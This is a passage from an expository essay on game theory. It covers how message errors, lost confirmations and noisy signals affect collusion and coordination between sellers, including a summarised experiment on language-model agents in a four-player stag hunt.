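| | Rival plays grim trigger | Rival always defects |
|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | 3 | δ |
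| Always defect | 5(1 − δ) + δ | 1 |

A grim player who meets a defector earns 0 in the first round and 1 in every later round, which averages δ, while the defector averages 5 − 4δ. At δ = 0, the table is the original dilemma. Once δ exceeds 1/2, each strategy is the best reply to itself, so the dilemma becomes a coordination game.

This removes the copier's advantage. At δ = 0.4, a copier that sends m' and always defects averages 3.4 against a handshaker, more than the 3 that two handshakers earn. At δ = 0.8, it averages 1.8. The copier still earns 5 in the first round, but it then loses more than it gained because the handshaker stops cooperating.

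The coordination game can be hard, though, because grim trigger is the riskier choice until δ reaches 0.6. *Cooperation, but no reciprocity* (Breitmoser, 2012) reports that laboratory subjects begin to cooperate predictably only when δ is substantially above the level at which grim trigger becomes an equilibrium.

Aumann's objection to announcements in the stag hunt applies here too, because a seller that intends to defect would rather face a grim player than another defector. The handshake avoids this because it depends on who sends the message rather than on its content. As long as only grim newcomers send m', the message identifies them, and with δ above 1/2, no seller that could join them gains by defecting instead.

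### How many newcomers a handshake needs

The following calculation adds message errors to this game as an illustration and does not come from a published model. There are only two messages, m and m', and each message sent has an independent probability ε of arriving as the other. Incumbents send m and always defect. Newcomers send m', play grim trigger if they receive m', and always defect if they receive m.

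A newcomer misreads an incumbent's m as m' with probability ε. It then cooperates once before discovering the mistake, which lowers its average payoff from 1 to δ, so its expected loss is ε(1 − δ). The same mistake raises the incumbent's average payoff against newcomers to 1 + 4ε(1 − δ).

When two newcomers meet, both messages arrive correctly with probability (1 − ε)² and each player earns 3. With probability 2ε(1 − ε), one of them cooperates while the other defects, and they earn δ and 5 − 4δ. With probability ε², both defect. A newcomer's average against another newcomer is therefore

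V = 3(1 − ε)² + ε(1 − ε)(5 − 3δ) + ε².

If newcomers make up a share x of the population, they do better than incumbents when

x[V − 1 − 4ε(1 − δ)] > (1 − x)ε(1 − δ),

which simplifies to

x > ε(1 − δ) / [2 − 4ε + (3δ − 1)ε²].

Newcomers without messages would have to play grim trigger against everyone. They would do better than incumbents only if their share exceeded (1 − δ)/(3δ − 1).

| | No messages | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.2 |
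|---|---|---|---|
| δ = 0.8 | 14% | 0.6% | 3.2% |
| δ = 0.55 | 69% | 1.2% | 7.3% |

Even an unreliable channel makes entry much easier. Without messages, a newcomer has to test every partner by cooperating in the first round, and it loses 1 − δ whenever the partner is an incumbent. With messages, it takes this loss only when it misreads an incumbent's message. At δ = 0.8, the handshake is worse than having no messages only if more than about 41 per cent of messages arrive wrong.

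Errors also don't help the newcomers in this example. The required share is zero at ε = 0 and rises with ε. In Bhaskar's theorem, stable outcomes are efficient when messages occasionally go wrong. That result depends on errors that lower the payoffs of incumbents who punish an unused message. But incumbents who always defect can't punish newcomers any further. A newcomer that defects against them earns 1, the same as they earn among themselves.

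The outcome is different if the incumbents already collude at a moderate price. Suppose they earn 2 per round with each other but respond to m' by defecting for ever. Newcomers earn 1 against incumbents and 3 with each other, so without errors they must make up more than a third of the population to out-earn the incumbents. With errors, a false m' occasionally starts a price war between two incumbents, so, as in the coordination game, incumbents would stop punishing m'. The population could then move to the high price. Errors may therefore affect how profitable existing collusion becomes more than whether collusion starts.

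Errors can also bring the copier back. In a population of handshakers, a player that receives m' can't be sure that its own m' arrived. Its partner will defect with probability ε, and grim trigger is worth playing only if

ε < (4δ − 2)/(3δ − 1).

At δ = 0.8, this allows error rates of up to 86 per cent, which is no restriction in practice. The limit falls to 31 per cent at δ = 0.55 and to 7.5 per cent at δ = 0.51. Above the limit, copiers earn more than handshakers and the cycle from the one-shot dilemma returns. Message errors therefore limit collusion most when agents are barely patient enough to sustain it.

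If the handshakers do take over, the errors soon stop mattering. At first they still lower payoffs. At δ = 0.8 and ε = 0.2, a population of only handshakers averages about 2.4 instead of 3 because some pairs fail to recognise each other. But when everyone sends m', a player that receives m knows it was an error and that its partner probably received m' and will cooperate, so it does better to play grim trigger after either message. Once all members do this, they earn 3 regardless of errors, much as Heller and Mohlin's agents eventually stop checking the signal.

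Having more messages lowers the share of newcomers required. With ten messages instead of two, and errors equally likely to produce any of the nine wrong ones, an incumbent's m turns into the newcomers' signal, m', only a ninth as often. At δ = 0.8 and ε = 0.05, the required share falls from 0.6 to 0.06 per cent. Babbling raises the required share. If incumbents choose between two messages at random and the channel works perfectly, newcomers need 5.9 per cent at δ = 0.8, about ten times as much as when all incumbents send m and 5 per cent of messages are garbled. Losing messages does less harm than garbling or babbling, since an incumbent's lost message cannot be mistaken for m'. Newcomers who treat a missing message as an m miss some chances to cooperate but never cooperate with a defector by mistake.

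The model leaves out much of what happens in a market, including false alarms during play. It has noise only in the opening messages.

It also has only two sellers per market. With three, six messages must arrive correctly for all the sellers to recognise each other. At ε = 0.05 this happens 74 per cent of the time, compared with 90 per cent for two sellers. A newcomer also needs both rivals to be newcomers, and the probability of that is about x² instead of x, so a small group of newcomers rarely gets the chance to collude.

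The calculation also includes only two strategies, and others could change the result. A seller that misread its partner's message could notice that the partner cooperated in the first round and start cooperating itself, so errors would do less harm. A copier could cooperate for a while before defecting. The calculation shows how large a group of newcomers must be before they start to gain, but not how a group of that size would form.

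### Dividing up a market

Some forms of collusion already look like a coordination game. *Communication, Renegotiation and Coordination with Private Values* (Heller and Kuzmics, 2021) considers two firms that want to divide two regions between them. Each has a monopoly if they serve different regions, but if they serve the same one, competition reduces their profit, to zero in the model. Each firm privately knows which region it prefers and how strongly.

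Heller and Kuzmics look for equilibria in which the firms, after exchanging messages, could not use another round of communication to agree on something better for both. They regard this test as the right extension of the secret handshake to players with private preferences. In their basic model, an equilibrium passes the test exactly when the firms never end up in the same region, choose the division both prefer if there is one, and reveal which region they want but not how much they want it. Each firm can do this by sending just a 0 or a 1 at the same time as the other. Heller and Kuzmics take this as an argument against allowing competitors even a brief exchange. They point to the 1997 US spectrum auctions, in which firms used the last digits of their bids to indicate which regions they wanted and managed to collude.

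Every message in this model arrives as sent. If messages could arrive wrong, the firms would sometimes disagree about which division they had agreed on. Suppose they choose the second division only if both ask for it, and each division is equally likely to be a firm's favourite. If each bit is flipped with probability 0.05, the firms end up competing in the same region in about 5 per cent of cases. Errors only hurt the firms here, because the firms use the messages to choose a division and have no inefficient convention that errors could undermine.

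The model also assumes that a firm earns nothing by entering its rival's region. A real firm might well make money there for a while, which would tempt it to cheat. Firms can use messages to settle who gets which region, but they still need repeated dealings, or something else that deters entry, to make the division last.

### Evolutionary models from 2025 and 2026

Several recent simulations study the dilemma without repeated-game strategies. Their agents respond to a signal but not to their partner's earlier actions, so the simulations test the handshake under conditions where, in theory, it should work poorly. None includes message errors.

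Song, Shen and Han (2025), in *Network reciprocity turns cheap talk into a force for cooperation*, let agents announce that they intend to cooperate, or stay silent, before they play. Agents follow one of four strategies: unconditional cooperators announce and cooperate; unconditional defectors stay silent and defect; conditional cooperators announce, then cooperate only if the other player also announced; and strategic defectors announce, then defect. The last two correspond to the handshaker and the copier, and both have their payoff reduced for the reasoning they do. Each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. Whatever the other player does, defecting gives r more than cooperating, and r = 0.2 counts as a strong dilemma.

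When any agent can meet any other, talk does not sustain cooperation unless selection is weak. If reasoning is free, the copiers take over, and if it costs 0.1, they first spread and then give way to silent defectors. Cooperation can survive on a 200 by 200 grid where each agent plays only with its four neighbours. At r = 0.2, the copiers still win if reasoning is free, but at a cost between about 0.16 and 0.26 they die out, and both kinds of cooperator survive alongside silent defectors. Above roughly 0.27, the defectors take over.

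The surviving strategies replace each other in a cycle. Conditional cooperators displace silent defectors, unconditional cooperators displace conditional ones because they avoid the reasoning cost, and silent defectors displace unconditional cooperators by exploiting them. The grid matters because clusters of handshakers mostly meet each other, which has a similar effect to a larger share of newcomers in the calculation above. Song, Shen and Han leave noise in the signals to future work. *Complete strategy spaces reveal hidden pathways to cooperation* (2025) extends this type of model to all eight possible strategies but still assumes noiseless signals.

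In *Exploration enhances cooperation in the multi-agent communication system*, Song, Shen and colleagues (2026) use the same eight strategies but add randomness. With a small probability μ, an agent adopts a strategy at random instead of imitating a neighbour. They simulated 2,500 agents on five kinds of network, with both r and the reasoning cost drawn from the range 0 to 0.3. On grids, small-world networks and random networks, cooperation peaked at μ of about 0.001.

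At very low exploration rates (μ), a population that started with silent defectors stayed that way. At μ = 0.0001, handshakers occasionally spread and cooperation rose sharply, but long periods of defection followed each collapse. At μ = 0.01 and above, random changes broke up cooperative clusters before they could grow. The best rate was high enough to end defection quickly but low enough to leave the clusters intact. Exploration barely helped in populations where any two agents could meet, and it reduced cooperation on networks with a few highly connected agents.

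This resembles the claim that noise helps a population escape a bad outcome, but the noise here is exploration, meaning random changes of strategy. Song, Shen and colleagues state explicitly that exploration is not an error in signal transmission. Exploration supplies the newcomers, whereas message errors affect whether they recognise each other. The finding suggests that sellers who experiment a little may find collusion more often than sellers who never do, but it is not evidence about the effect of message errors.

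*The Co-evolution of Costly Signaling and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Abolhasani, Moghimi-Araghi and Salahshour, 2026) models a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1. Agents choose among 100 signals, each of which reduces the sender's payoff by a fixed amount of up to 0.5. Each agent inherits a tendency to send particular signals and a rule for which signals to cooperate with. Among 1,800 agents who met at random, cooperation persisted but remained less common than defection, and in most meetings one agent cooperated while the other defected. In a stag hunt with payoffs of 5, 0, 3 and 1, nearly everyone came to cooperate. On a grid of 1,600 agents, cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma rose substantially.

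The mechanism in the dilemma is close to Wiseman and Yilankaya's cycle, with many signals in use at once. A signal that attracts cooperation spreads, then draws exploiters and loses its value, and agents switch to another. Salahshour's earlier model, in *Evolution of costly signaling and partial cooperation* (2019), produced the same turnover, with close to half of all strategies cooperative. In that model, agents stop being adapted to signals they rarely meet, so rules that cooperate with a rare signal barely lower an agent's payoff and can spread.

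Abolhasani and colleagues tried to reproduce this with equations for the average population. When the equations treated an agent's signals and responses as unrelated, cooperation in the dilemma collapsed. It survived once they added a bonus for cooperating with rare signals. But they set this bonus at up to 1.4, while cooperating when nearly everyone else defects lowers an agent's payoff by only 1, so the bonus alone is enough to make cooperation the better choice. The equations show that protecting rare signals would be enough to sustain cooperation. The evidence that this protection arises by itself comes from the simulations, in which every signal arrives as sent.

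## When lost messages prevent shared knowledge

Lost messages did little harm in the handshake calculation because the worst they could cause was a missed chance to cooperate. But when players need messages to create shared knowledge, lost messages can rule out coordination, according to an argument in game theory, even if losses are rare and both players would gain from coordinating.

A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on without end. Common knowledge is hard to create by email because the sender doesn't know whether the email arrived. A reply would confirm that it did, but then the person replying doesn't know whether the reply arrived.

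### Two generals

The classic illustration is the coordinated attack problem. *Approximate Common Knowledge and Co-ordination* (Morris and Shin, 1996) adapts a version by Halpern and Moses. Two divisions of an army are camped on separate hilltops above an enemy. They win only if the enemy is unprepared and both attack at dawn. The first division's general knows whether the enemy is unprepared, but can tell the second division's general only by messenger, and messengers sometimes get lost.

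Suppose the generals will never attack a prepared enemy or attack alone. The second general can't attack without a message, because the enemy may be prepared. The first therefore can't attack without confirmation that the message arrived. The second then needs to know that the confirmation arrived, and so on. No number of messages is enough, and no other way of exchanging unreliable messages works either.

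This proof assumes that the generals won't accept even the smallest chance of attacking alone. Suppose instead that a joint victory is worth 1 to the army, a failed attack is worth −2, and one messenger in ten gets lost. The first general could attack whenever the enemy is unprepared, and the second whenever a message arrives. The army's average payoff when the enemy is unprepared would then be 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.7. This works if the generals follow orders, as two agents run by the same operator might. But rival sellers' agents each do what is best for their own seller once they have seen which messages arrived.

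### The electronic mail game

Rubinstein's *The Electronic Mail Game* (1989) studies players who act in their own interest. The version below recasts them as sellers and uses the payoffs from Strzalecki's *Depth of Reasoning and Higher Order Beliefs* (2014), which differ slightly from Rubinstein's. Demand is weak or strong with equal probability, and each seller either raises its price or leaves it unchanged.

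| | Rival raises | Rival holds |
|---|---|---|
| Raise, demand strong | 1 | −2 |
| Raise, demand weak | −2 | −2 |
| Hold, demand strong or weak | 0 | 0 |

Neither seller is tempted to cheat here, because raising its price is the best reply when demand is strong and the rival raises. Both could therefore raise if strong demand were common knowledge. A seller that knows demand is strong should raise if it thinks the probability that its rival will raise is above 2/3.

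Only seller 1 observes demand. If demand is strong, its computer automatically emails seller 2's computer, which sends back a confirmation. Seller 1's computer confirms the confirmation, and this continues until a message gets lost. Each message gets lost with probability ε. Each seller then sees how many messages its own computer sent and sets its price. A seller can't tell whether its last message got lost or the reply to it did.

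With ε = 0.1, the argument runs as follows.

1. If demand is weak, seller 1 knows this and holds.
2. If seller 2 has received nothing, either demand is weak (probability 0.5) or it is strong and the first message got lost (0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05). Seller 2 therefore gives weak demand a probability of 0.5/0.55, or about 0.91. Raising would earn at most about −1.7 on average, so it holds.
3. If seller 1 has sent one message and heard nothing, either the message got lost (0.1) or it arrived and the confirmation got lost (0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09). The probability that its own message got lost is 0.1/0.19, or about 0.53. In that case seller 2 holds, by step 2. Raising would earn at most about −0.6, so seller 1 holds even though it knows demand is strong.
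4. If seller 2 has received the first message but no answer to its confirmation, it makes the same calculation. With probability 0.53, its confirmation got lost, and seller 1 is then in the position described in step 3 and holds. So seller 2 holds too.

The same step applies after any number of messages. The probability that the sender's last message got lost is always

ε / [ε + (1 − ε)ε] = 1/(2 − ε).

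When demand is strong, at least 20 messages in a row arrive about one time in eight. Both sellers then know that demand is strong, know that the other knows, and so on through many levels, but they both still hold.

A more reliable channel doesn't help. Even as ε approaches zero, the waiting seller puts the chance that its message was lost at 1/2 or more, so it is never 2/3 sure that its rival will raise.

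The result depends on raising prices being risky. Morris and Shin also consider payoffs that make both generals lose if only one attacks. If that loss is 2, a general will attack if it believes there is at least a 0.4 probability that the other will too, and a sender waiting for its first confirmation already puts the probability that its message arrived at 0.47. When the required probability is below 0.5 and the enemy is unlikely to be prepared, they find that an equilibrium with frequent joint attacks exists however the messages are exchanged. With a 5 per cent chance that the enemy is prepared, the generals can attack together at least 85 per cent of the time.

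In the repeated prisoner's dilemma from earlier sections, grim trigger requires a probability above 1/2 only when the discount factor is below 0.6. If this reasoning carries over, lost confirmations threaten collusion mainly between sellers that are barely patient enough to sustain it. Message errors had a similar effect in the handshake calculation.

### How fewer confirmations help

The sellers in Rubinstein's game can reach many levels of knowledge without getting close to common knowledge in the sense that matters for their decisions. Monderer and Samet (1989), in *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs*, proposed a different measure of closeness. A fact is common p-belief if every player believes with probability at least p that it is true, believes with probability at least p that all the others are this confident too, and so on. In a game with finitely many actions, a strict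 equilibrium (one in which each player would lose by deviating) survives if the payoffs are common p-belief and p is close enough to 1.

With endless confirmations, strong demand never becomes common p-belief for any p of 1/2 or more. If seller 1 instead sends a single message and there are no confirmations, it is 0.9 sure that the message arrived, which is enough for it to raise its price. If seller 2 receives the message, it is certain that demand is strong and can expect seller 1 to raise its price. Both sellers therefore raise their prices 90 per cent of the time when demand is strong. Confirmations make coordination harder because a missing one gives the sender a reason to doubt that its message arrived.

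*Efficient Communication in the Electronic Mail Game* (De Jaegher, 2007) analyzes an automatic exchange with a maximum length. If the players coordinate at all, each takes the risky action only after receiving every message it could receive. If each message is lost with probability ε = 0.1, the chance that both sellers raise prices when demand is strong therefore falls quickly as the maximum length increases.

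| Maximum number of messages | Both sellers raise |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 2 | 81% |
| 5 | 59% |
| 10 | 35% |
| No limit | 0% |

Seller 2 does best with one message, because it then never raises its price alone. Seller 1 prefers to get one confirmation, which moves the risk of raising alone to seller 2.

Players who can choose whether to reply may avoid long exchanges. In *Coordinated action in the Electronic Mail Game*, Binmore and Samuelson (2001) make messages voluntary and costly. Their game has several equilibria, including one in which players ignore messages and one in which a single message is enough. But de Jaegher points out that equilibria with many confirmations can survive too. If each seller expects the other to wait for ten messages, both have to wait.

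These long exchanges work only if every confirmation proves that the previous message arrived. De Jaegher lets players send a simple "OK" even if they have received nothing. Suppose a seller gets an "OK" without having sent a message. Sending an "OK" is costly, and a rival that planned to hold would have no reason to send one, so the seller should conclude that its rival intends to raise, and raise too. But if an unprompted "OK" works as well as a real confirmation, players don't need to wait for the earlier messages. Among the equilibria of this kind, only those with at most one confirmation pass de Jaegher's test, and he finds that longer exchanges aren't evolutionarily stable either.

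A mediator who informs both players about the game can also help them coordinate, if few enough messages get lost (*Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"*, 2003). In *Correlation in the Multiplayer Electronic Mail Game* (2012), Coles and Shorrer find that larger groups may be able to coordinate if their messages tend to arrive or fail together. A pricing platform that sends every seller the same notice might provide both conditions.

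These replies show ways to avoid the problem, but it can still arise. Morris (2000), in *Faulty Communication*, finds that coordination can also fail when the timing is more realistic, or when more than two players meet publicly but never all at once. It may even fail when players choose whether to communicate.

Delays can cause the same failure. In another of Morris and Shin's examples, every message arrives either immediately or after a short delay, and the generals can't compare clocks. A general loses heavily while attacking alone, so each wants to wait until the other has probably started. The first general wants to start after the second, but the second won't start before the first, so neither ever attacks. Pricing programs could avoid this by naming a time for the price increase, as long as their clocks agree.

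Sellers also choose from a wide range of prices, and small doubts then have a different effect. Suppose two sellers want to match each other's price exactly. One observes demand, and the other gets a report that is wrong with probability ε. Each moves its strong-demand price slightly towards its weak-demand price, in case the other has the wrong information. If one seller's two prices differ by g, the other's best reply has a difference of only (1 − 2ε)g. The first then responds to this smaller difference in the same way, so in equilibrium

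g = (1 − 2ε)²g,

which is possible only if g = 0. Morris and Shin give this argument for two people choosing where to meet on a long street. Applied to sellers, it means that they charge one price whatever the demand, but the argument does not rule out a high price. Noise might therefore make a collusive price less flexible without bringing it down.

### Players who don't follow the argument to the end

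Rubinstein found his result counterintuitive and thought this might be because people do not reason by mathematical induction. Strzalecki models players who take a limited number of reasoning steps and believe others take fewer. In the seller version, a level-0 player always raises. A level-1 player expects to face a level-0 player, so it holds only if it is seller 1 and demand is weak, or if it is seller 2 and has received no message.

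A level-2 seller 1 that has sent one message and heard nothing must guess its rival's level. It holds its price if it expects a level-1 rival and raises it if it thinks a level-0 rival is likely enough. If players at higher levels continue to put enough weight on rivals well below them, there is some number of messages after which every player raises, whatever its level. Strzalecki shows that this can remain true when fewer than a third of players reason without limit. But if every player thinks its rival is exactly one level below it, the number of messages required grows without limit as the player's level rises.

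Strzalecki compares this with an experiment that Camerer reported in 2003. In early repetitions, no subject chose the safe action after six or more messages. With experience, subjects waited for more messages before taking the risk, and eventually wanted more than the experiment allowed. If software agents learn the same way, limited reasoning would help them coordinate in a new market but would help less after many rounds of play.

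### Why Bhaskar's theorem still holds

In Bhaskar's model, rare message errors help a population reach the efficient outcome, while in Rubinstein's game rare message losses prevent it. The results do not conflict, because the models have different assumptions.

Rubinstein's players are uncertain about which game they are playing. Raising the price is a mistake if demand is weak, so seller 2 must hold its price when it receives no message, and all the later doubts follow from this. In Bhaskar's population, everyone knows the payoffs. A member may be wrong about which message its partner sent or received, but no hidden state makes the efficient action a mistake, so these doubts don't arise.

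A seller waiting for a confirmation also has to reason about what its rival thinks the seller knows, with as many levels of such reasoning as there are messages. Members of an evolving population don't need to reason this way, because strategies spread if they earn more. A newcomer using the secret handshake exchanges one message with its partner and then acts. If it receives the right signal, it can be nearly certain that its own arrived too, as in the single-message version of the electronic mail game.

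Rubinstein fixes the rule for sending messages and asks which actions are consistent with it. Bhaskar asks whether a small group can displace an inefficient strategy by using a message that nobody else sends. The group has no such message when confirmations are automatic, as they are in Rubinstein's model. De Jaegher's unprompted "OK" provides one, and inefficient equilibria with long exchanges then fail for a reason similar to the one Bhaskar gives.

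### Telling language-model agents that messages are hidden

Rubinstein's players know exactly how unreliable their channel is, but an AI agent may not know that it is missing messages. *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou, 2026) tested whether this matters in a four-player stag hunt, following an earlier experiment in which one-word messages produced nearly full cooperation. Each agent earned 10 if all four hunted the stag. An agent that hunted a hare earned 3 whatever the others did, and one that hunted the stag without everyone else earned nothing. An agent therefore did better on average by hunting the stag only if there was more than a 30 per cent chance that all three others would too. If the others chose independently and were equally likely to hunt the stag, each had to be at least 67 per cent likely to do so.

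Each trial had five rounds, and in each round every agent broadcast one word and then chose its action. The study covered 720 trials and six model families in three line-ups. The figures below come from the main line-up, which had one agent each from the Mixtral, Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families.

El Mir and colleagues compared three patterns of visibility. In a broadcast, every agent saw all the messages. In a ring, each agent saw only its two neighbours' messages. In a star, one central agent saw every message, while the others saw only the central agent's. The disclosed version of the prompt specified whose messages each agent could see, and the silent version omitted this. The table shows the percentage of rounds in which all four agents hunted the stag, with 20 trials for each figure.

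| | Broadcast | Ring | Star |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits disclosed | 70 | 5 | 0 |
| Limits silent | 100 | 100 | 80 |

In the disclosed ring, Llama and Qwen still hunted the stag in 67 and 59 per cent of their choices, but Mixtral and DeepSeek did so in only 7 and 8 per cent. The hunt fails if any model defects, so these two were enough to prevent cooperation. The silent ring's results held up when El Mir and colleagues replaced some models with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with cooperation at 96 to 100 per cent.

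El Mir and colleagues conclude that cooperation failed because agents reasoned about the hidden information, not because they lacked it. They present this as established in their abstract, but call the mechanism a conjecture in the paper itself. The two versions also differed in more than disclosure, because the disclosed prompt told agents to consider what unseen players might have said and asked, "Is it safe to cooperate?" That question alone could make an agent cautious. The appendix appears to include it in every disclosed condition. If so, the question did not destroy cooperation by itself, since cooperation still reached 70 per cent in the disclosed broadcast condition, but it may have had a larger effect on agents that knew of unseen players.

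The silent prompt also left out the number of players, so an agent that saw three messages had no reason to suspect a fourth. That omission alone may have raised cooperation. In the study's ordinary baseline, agents saw every message, knew there were four players and read nothing about visibility, and all four cooperated in 77 per cent of rounds. In the silent broadcast, agents also saw every message, and the main difference from the baseline was the missing number, but all four cooperated in 100 per cent of rounds.

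The two versions also gave agents different records of earlier rounds. In the silent version, agents never saw what hidden players had said or done. The appendix describes no such filter for the disclosed version, so those agents may have seen every past defection. A cleaner test would keep the histories the same and change only the sentence in the prompt about hidden messages. It could also tell some agents that messages were hidden when none were. The main set of models dates from 2024, and newer models may respond differently.

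Agents can also become suspicious without being warned. In another condition, El Mir and colleagues planted an agent that always said "stag" but hunted a hare about half the time. The other agents hunted the stag 97 per cent of the time in the first round and 48 per cent by the fifth. Hiding a channel's faults from agents may therefore preserve cooperation only until they see results that give them reason to doubt it.

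The experiment somewhat supports the idea that knowing a channel is imperfect can do more harm than losing messages, at least when the messages add little. Agents in the silent ring missed one of the other three players' words each round, but that word probably matched the two they saw. In the electronic mail game, by contrast, seller 2 learns from the first message that demand is strong. If that message is lost, seller 2 has no reason to raise its price, whether or not it knows that messages can go missing.

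## Silence and vague messages as signals

In the electronic mail game, a seller that receives nothing can't tell whether demand is weak or a message was lost, and this doubt keeps prices from rising. But when two sellers' interests partly conflict, the same doubt can help them communicate, because one of them can then stay silent without revealing what it knows.

### The carrier pigeon

The standard example comes from *Communication, correlated equilibria and incentive compatibility* (Myerson, 1994), and a blog post, *An Example Where Imperfect Message Transmission Helps* (2007), sets out its payoffs. Myerson labels the states and actions only with letters, but the example can also describe a market. The sender is a seller that knows whether demand is strong or weak, each equally likely. The receiver is a rival that doesn't know and must raise, hold or cut its price. Each cell gives the sender's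 payoff and then the receiver's.

| | Receiver raises | Receiver holds | Receiver cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand strong | 2, 3 | 0, 2 | −1, 0 |
| Demand weak | 1, 0 | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |

If the receiver assigns probability p to strong demand, it expects 3p from raising, 2 from holding and 3(1 − p) from cutting. It should raise if p is above 2/3, cut if p is below 1/3, and hold in between. Without any information it holds, and the sender earns 1 on average while the receiver earns 2.

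Suppose every message arrives, and the sender speaks only when demand is strong. The receiver can then infer from silence that demand is weak, so it cuts its price and the sender earns 0. The sender would earn 1 by claiming that demand is strong. Since the receiver can work this out, it ignores the messages and always holds its price.

Now suppose the sender's only messenger is a pigeon that gets lost half the time. The sender releases it only when demand is strong. If the pigeon arrives, the receiver knows that demand is strong and raises its price. If no pigeon arrives, Bayes' rule gives

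P(strong | no pigeon) = (½ × ½) / (½ × ½ + ½ × 1) = 1/3.

At this belief, holding and cutting are equally good for the receiver, so it can hold. The sender then has no reason to lie. When demand is weak, the sender earns 2 by staying silent and would average 1.5 by sending a false message. When demand is strong, it averages 1 by releasing the pigeon and earns 0 by staying silent. The sender's average payoff rises from 1 to 1.5, and the receiver's from 2 to 2.25.

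This arrangement works only if at least half of the pigeons get lost. If pigeons get lost with probability λ, the receiver's belief after silence is λ/(1 + λ), which reaches 1/3 only when λ is at least 1/2. The receiver would cut its price after silence if fewer pigeons got lost, while losing more of them would keep the arrangement intact but reduce both sellers' gains. An earlier paper, *Incentive Constraints and Optimal Communication Systems* (Myerson, 1987), credits Farrell with a game of this kind, in which informative communication requires some noise.

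The sellers must also have no more reliable channel. If the sender had a telephone, it would call whenever demand was strong, because a message that is sure to arrive earns it 2 instead of 1. The receiver would then treat the absence of a call as proof of weak demand. Software that alerts the receiver to failed deliveries would have the same effect, since silence without an alert could only mean that the sender had chosen not to write.

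Silence can have innocent explanations even on a perfect channel. Blume and colleagues describe a model by Austen-Smith (1994) in which the sender may have no information, and the receiver can't tell whether it has any. An informed sender can then hide among the uninformed by staying silent. This makes some communication possible at levels of conflict where it would otherwise fail. A seller that sometimes has no demand forecast could benefit too.

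### A little noise, a little more honesty

*Noisy Talk* extends this idea to a continuous range of states. The sender knows a number θ, which is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The receiver chooses an action a and loses (θ − a)², so it wants to match θ. The sender loses (θ + b − a)², so it wants the action to be θ + b, where b measures the conflict of interest. If θ is the best price given demand, the sender resembles a seller that wants its rival to charge a little more than the rival would choose.

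Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, solved the version in which every message arrives as sent. The sender reveals only which interval contains θ, because it would exaggerate any more precise report. At b = 0.1, the best equilibrium has two intervals, divided at 0.3. The receiver chooses 0.15 after a "low" message and 0.65 after a "high" one, and its average loss is 0.0308.

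Blume and colleagues then let one message in 126 arrive as a random draw from all possible messages. There is now an equilibrium with three intervals:

| θ lies between | The sender's message | The receiver's action |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0.04 | Any message except m₂ and m₃, at random | 0.10 |
| 0.04 and 0.32 | m₂ | 0.18 |
| 0.32 and 1 | m₃ | 0.66 |

There are infinitely many messages, so an error has zero chance of producing exactly m₂ or m₃, and the receiver can trust these two messages completely. Any other message is an error one time in six, in which case θ could be anything. The receiver therefore chooses 0.10 rather than the 0.02 that would suit the lowest group.

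This upward adjustment keeps the sender honest. A sender with θ = 0.04 wants an action of 0.14. Without noise, it would choose between 0.02 and 0.18, and would send m₂ because 0.18 is closer. With noise, it chooses between 0.10 and 0.18, which are equally far from 0.14, so it has no reason to exaggerate.

The receiver's average loss falls to 0.0300. Blume and colleagues split this change into three parts. The more informative messages reduce the loss by 0.0028. The errors add 0.0004, and the receiver's inability to tell errors from genuine messages adds another 0.0015. The sender gains as much as the receiver, since in equilibrium its average loss is always the receiver's plus b².

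They prove that for almost every b below 1/2, a small amount of noise allows a better equilibrium than any possible without noise. The exceptions are 1/8, 1/18 and the other values of the form 1/(2N²), where no communication system can do better than the best noiseless equilibrium. When b is between 1/4 and 1/2, a reliable channel conveys no information, but any amount of noise makes some communication possible.

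For smaller conflicts, however, the useful amount of noise can be tiny. At b = 0.1, the best error rate is one in 126, and even an impartial mediator could not improve on the result. Their formulas imply that this kind of equilibrium stops doing better than the noiseless one at an error rate of about 2.5 per cent. Sellers would also have to find this equilibrium, because there is still another in which the receiver ignores all messages.

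Noise does not help when the two players want the same action (b = 0). The sender can then reveal θ exactly if every message arrives as sent, and errors only reduce the average payoff in proportion to ε. So colluding sellers that agree on what they want gain nothing from an unreliable channel.

Better communication in this model also doesn't raise the receiver's price on average. The receiver always chooses its best estimate of θ, so its average action is 0.5 with or without noise. The sender's information makes the price follow demand more closely. Keeping the price above the receiver's own best choice would require something else, such as the threat of a price war.

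Blume and colleagues show that the same gains are possible when messages are lost rather than altered. The lowest group stays silent, and each of the other groups sends its own message. If nothing arrives, the receiver can't rule out a lost message, so it chooses a higher action than it would if silence could come only from the lowest group. As in the pigeon example, a lost message is an innocent explanation for silence, but here even a low loss rate can be enough to produce the gains.

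In all of these models, the receiver knows how often messages go wrong. *Underreaction and dynamic inconsistency in communication games under noise* (2023) instead considers players who share an interest, are uncertain about the channel's error rate, and try to minimise their worst expected loss. The receivers respond too little to messages. An agent that doesn't know how reliable its channel is might therefore miss much of the benefit.

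### When the signal itself is expensive

Costly signals differ because their cost makes them credible. A seller that raises its price before its rivals do loses sales in the meantime, so perhaps only a seller serious about higher prices would do this. If rivals see prices only through noise, they may miss a small increase or mistake it for an accident.

de Haan, Offerman and Sloof (2011), in *Noisy signaling*, studied this problem in theory and in the laboratory. Senders of high quality try to distinguish themselves from the rest by paying for a costly signal, and chance then distorts it. The theory predicts that those who want to stand out must spend more as noise increases, and the experiment confirmed this. In theory, an equilibrium in which high-quality senders stand out exists alongside one in which all senders behave alike at intermediate and high levels of noise. According to the working-paper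 version, *Noisy signaling* (2009), subjects moved towards behaving alike as noise increased.

The same version found that subjects also distinguished themselves at low levels of noise, where no equilibrium of that kind existed. People may signal successfully even where theory predicts they won't. *Signaling in deterministic and stochastic settings* (Jeitschko and Normann, 2012) compared signalling games with and without noise and found that the data fitted the noisy model better, partly because noise resembles the mistakes people make anyway.

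So noise makes a costly signal of good intentions more expensive, even though it can make a free message more believable. A seller that signals by raising its price while its rivals do not would have to raise it further or keep it high for longer, and some sellers would give up.

### Codes that both sides want to keep

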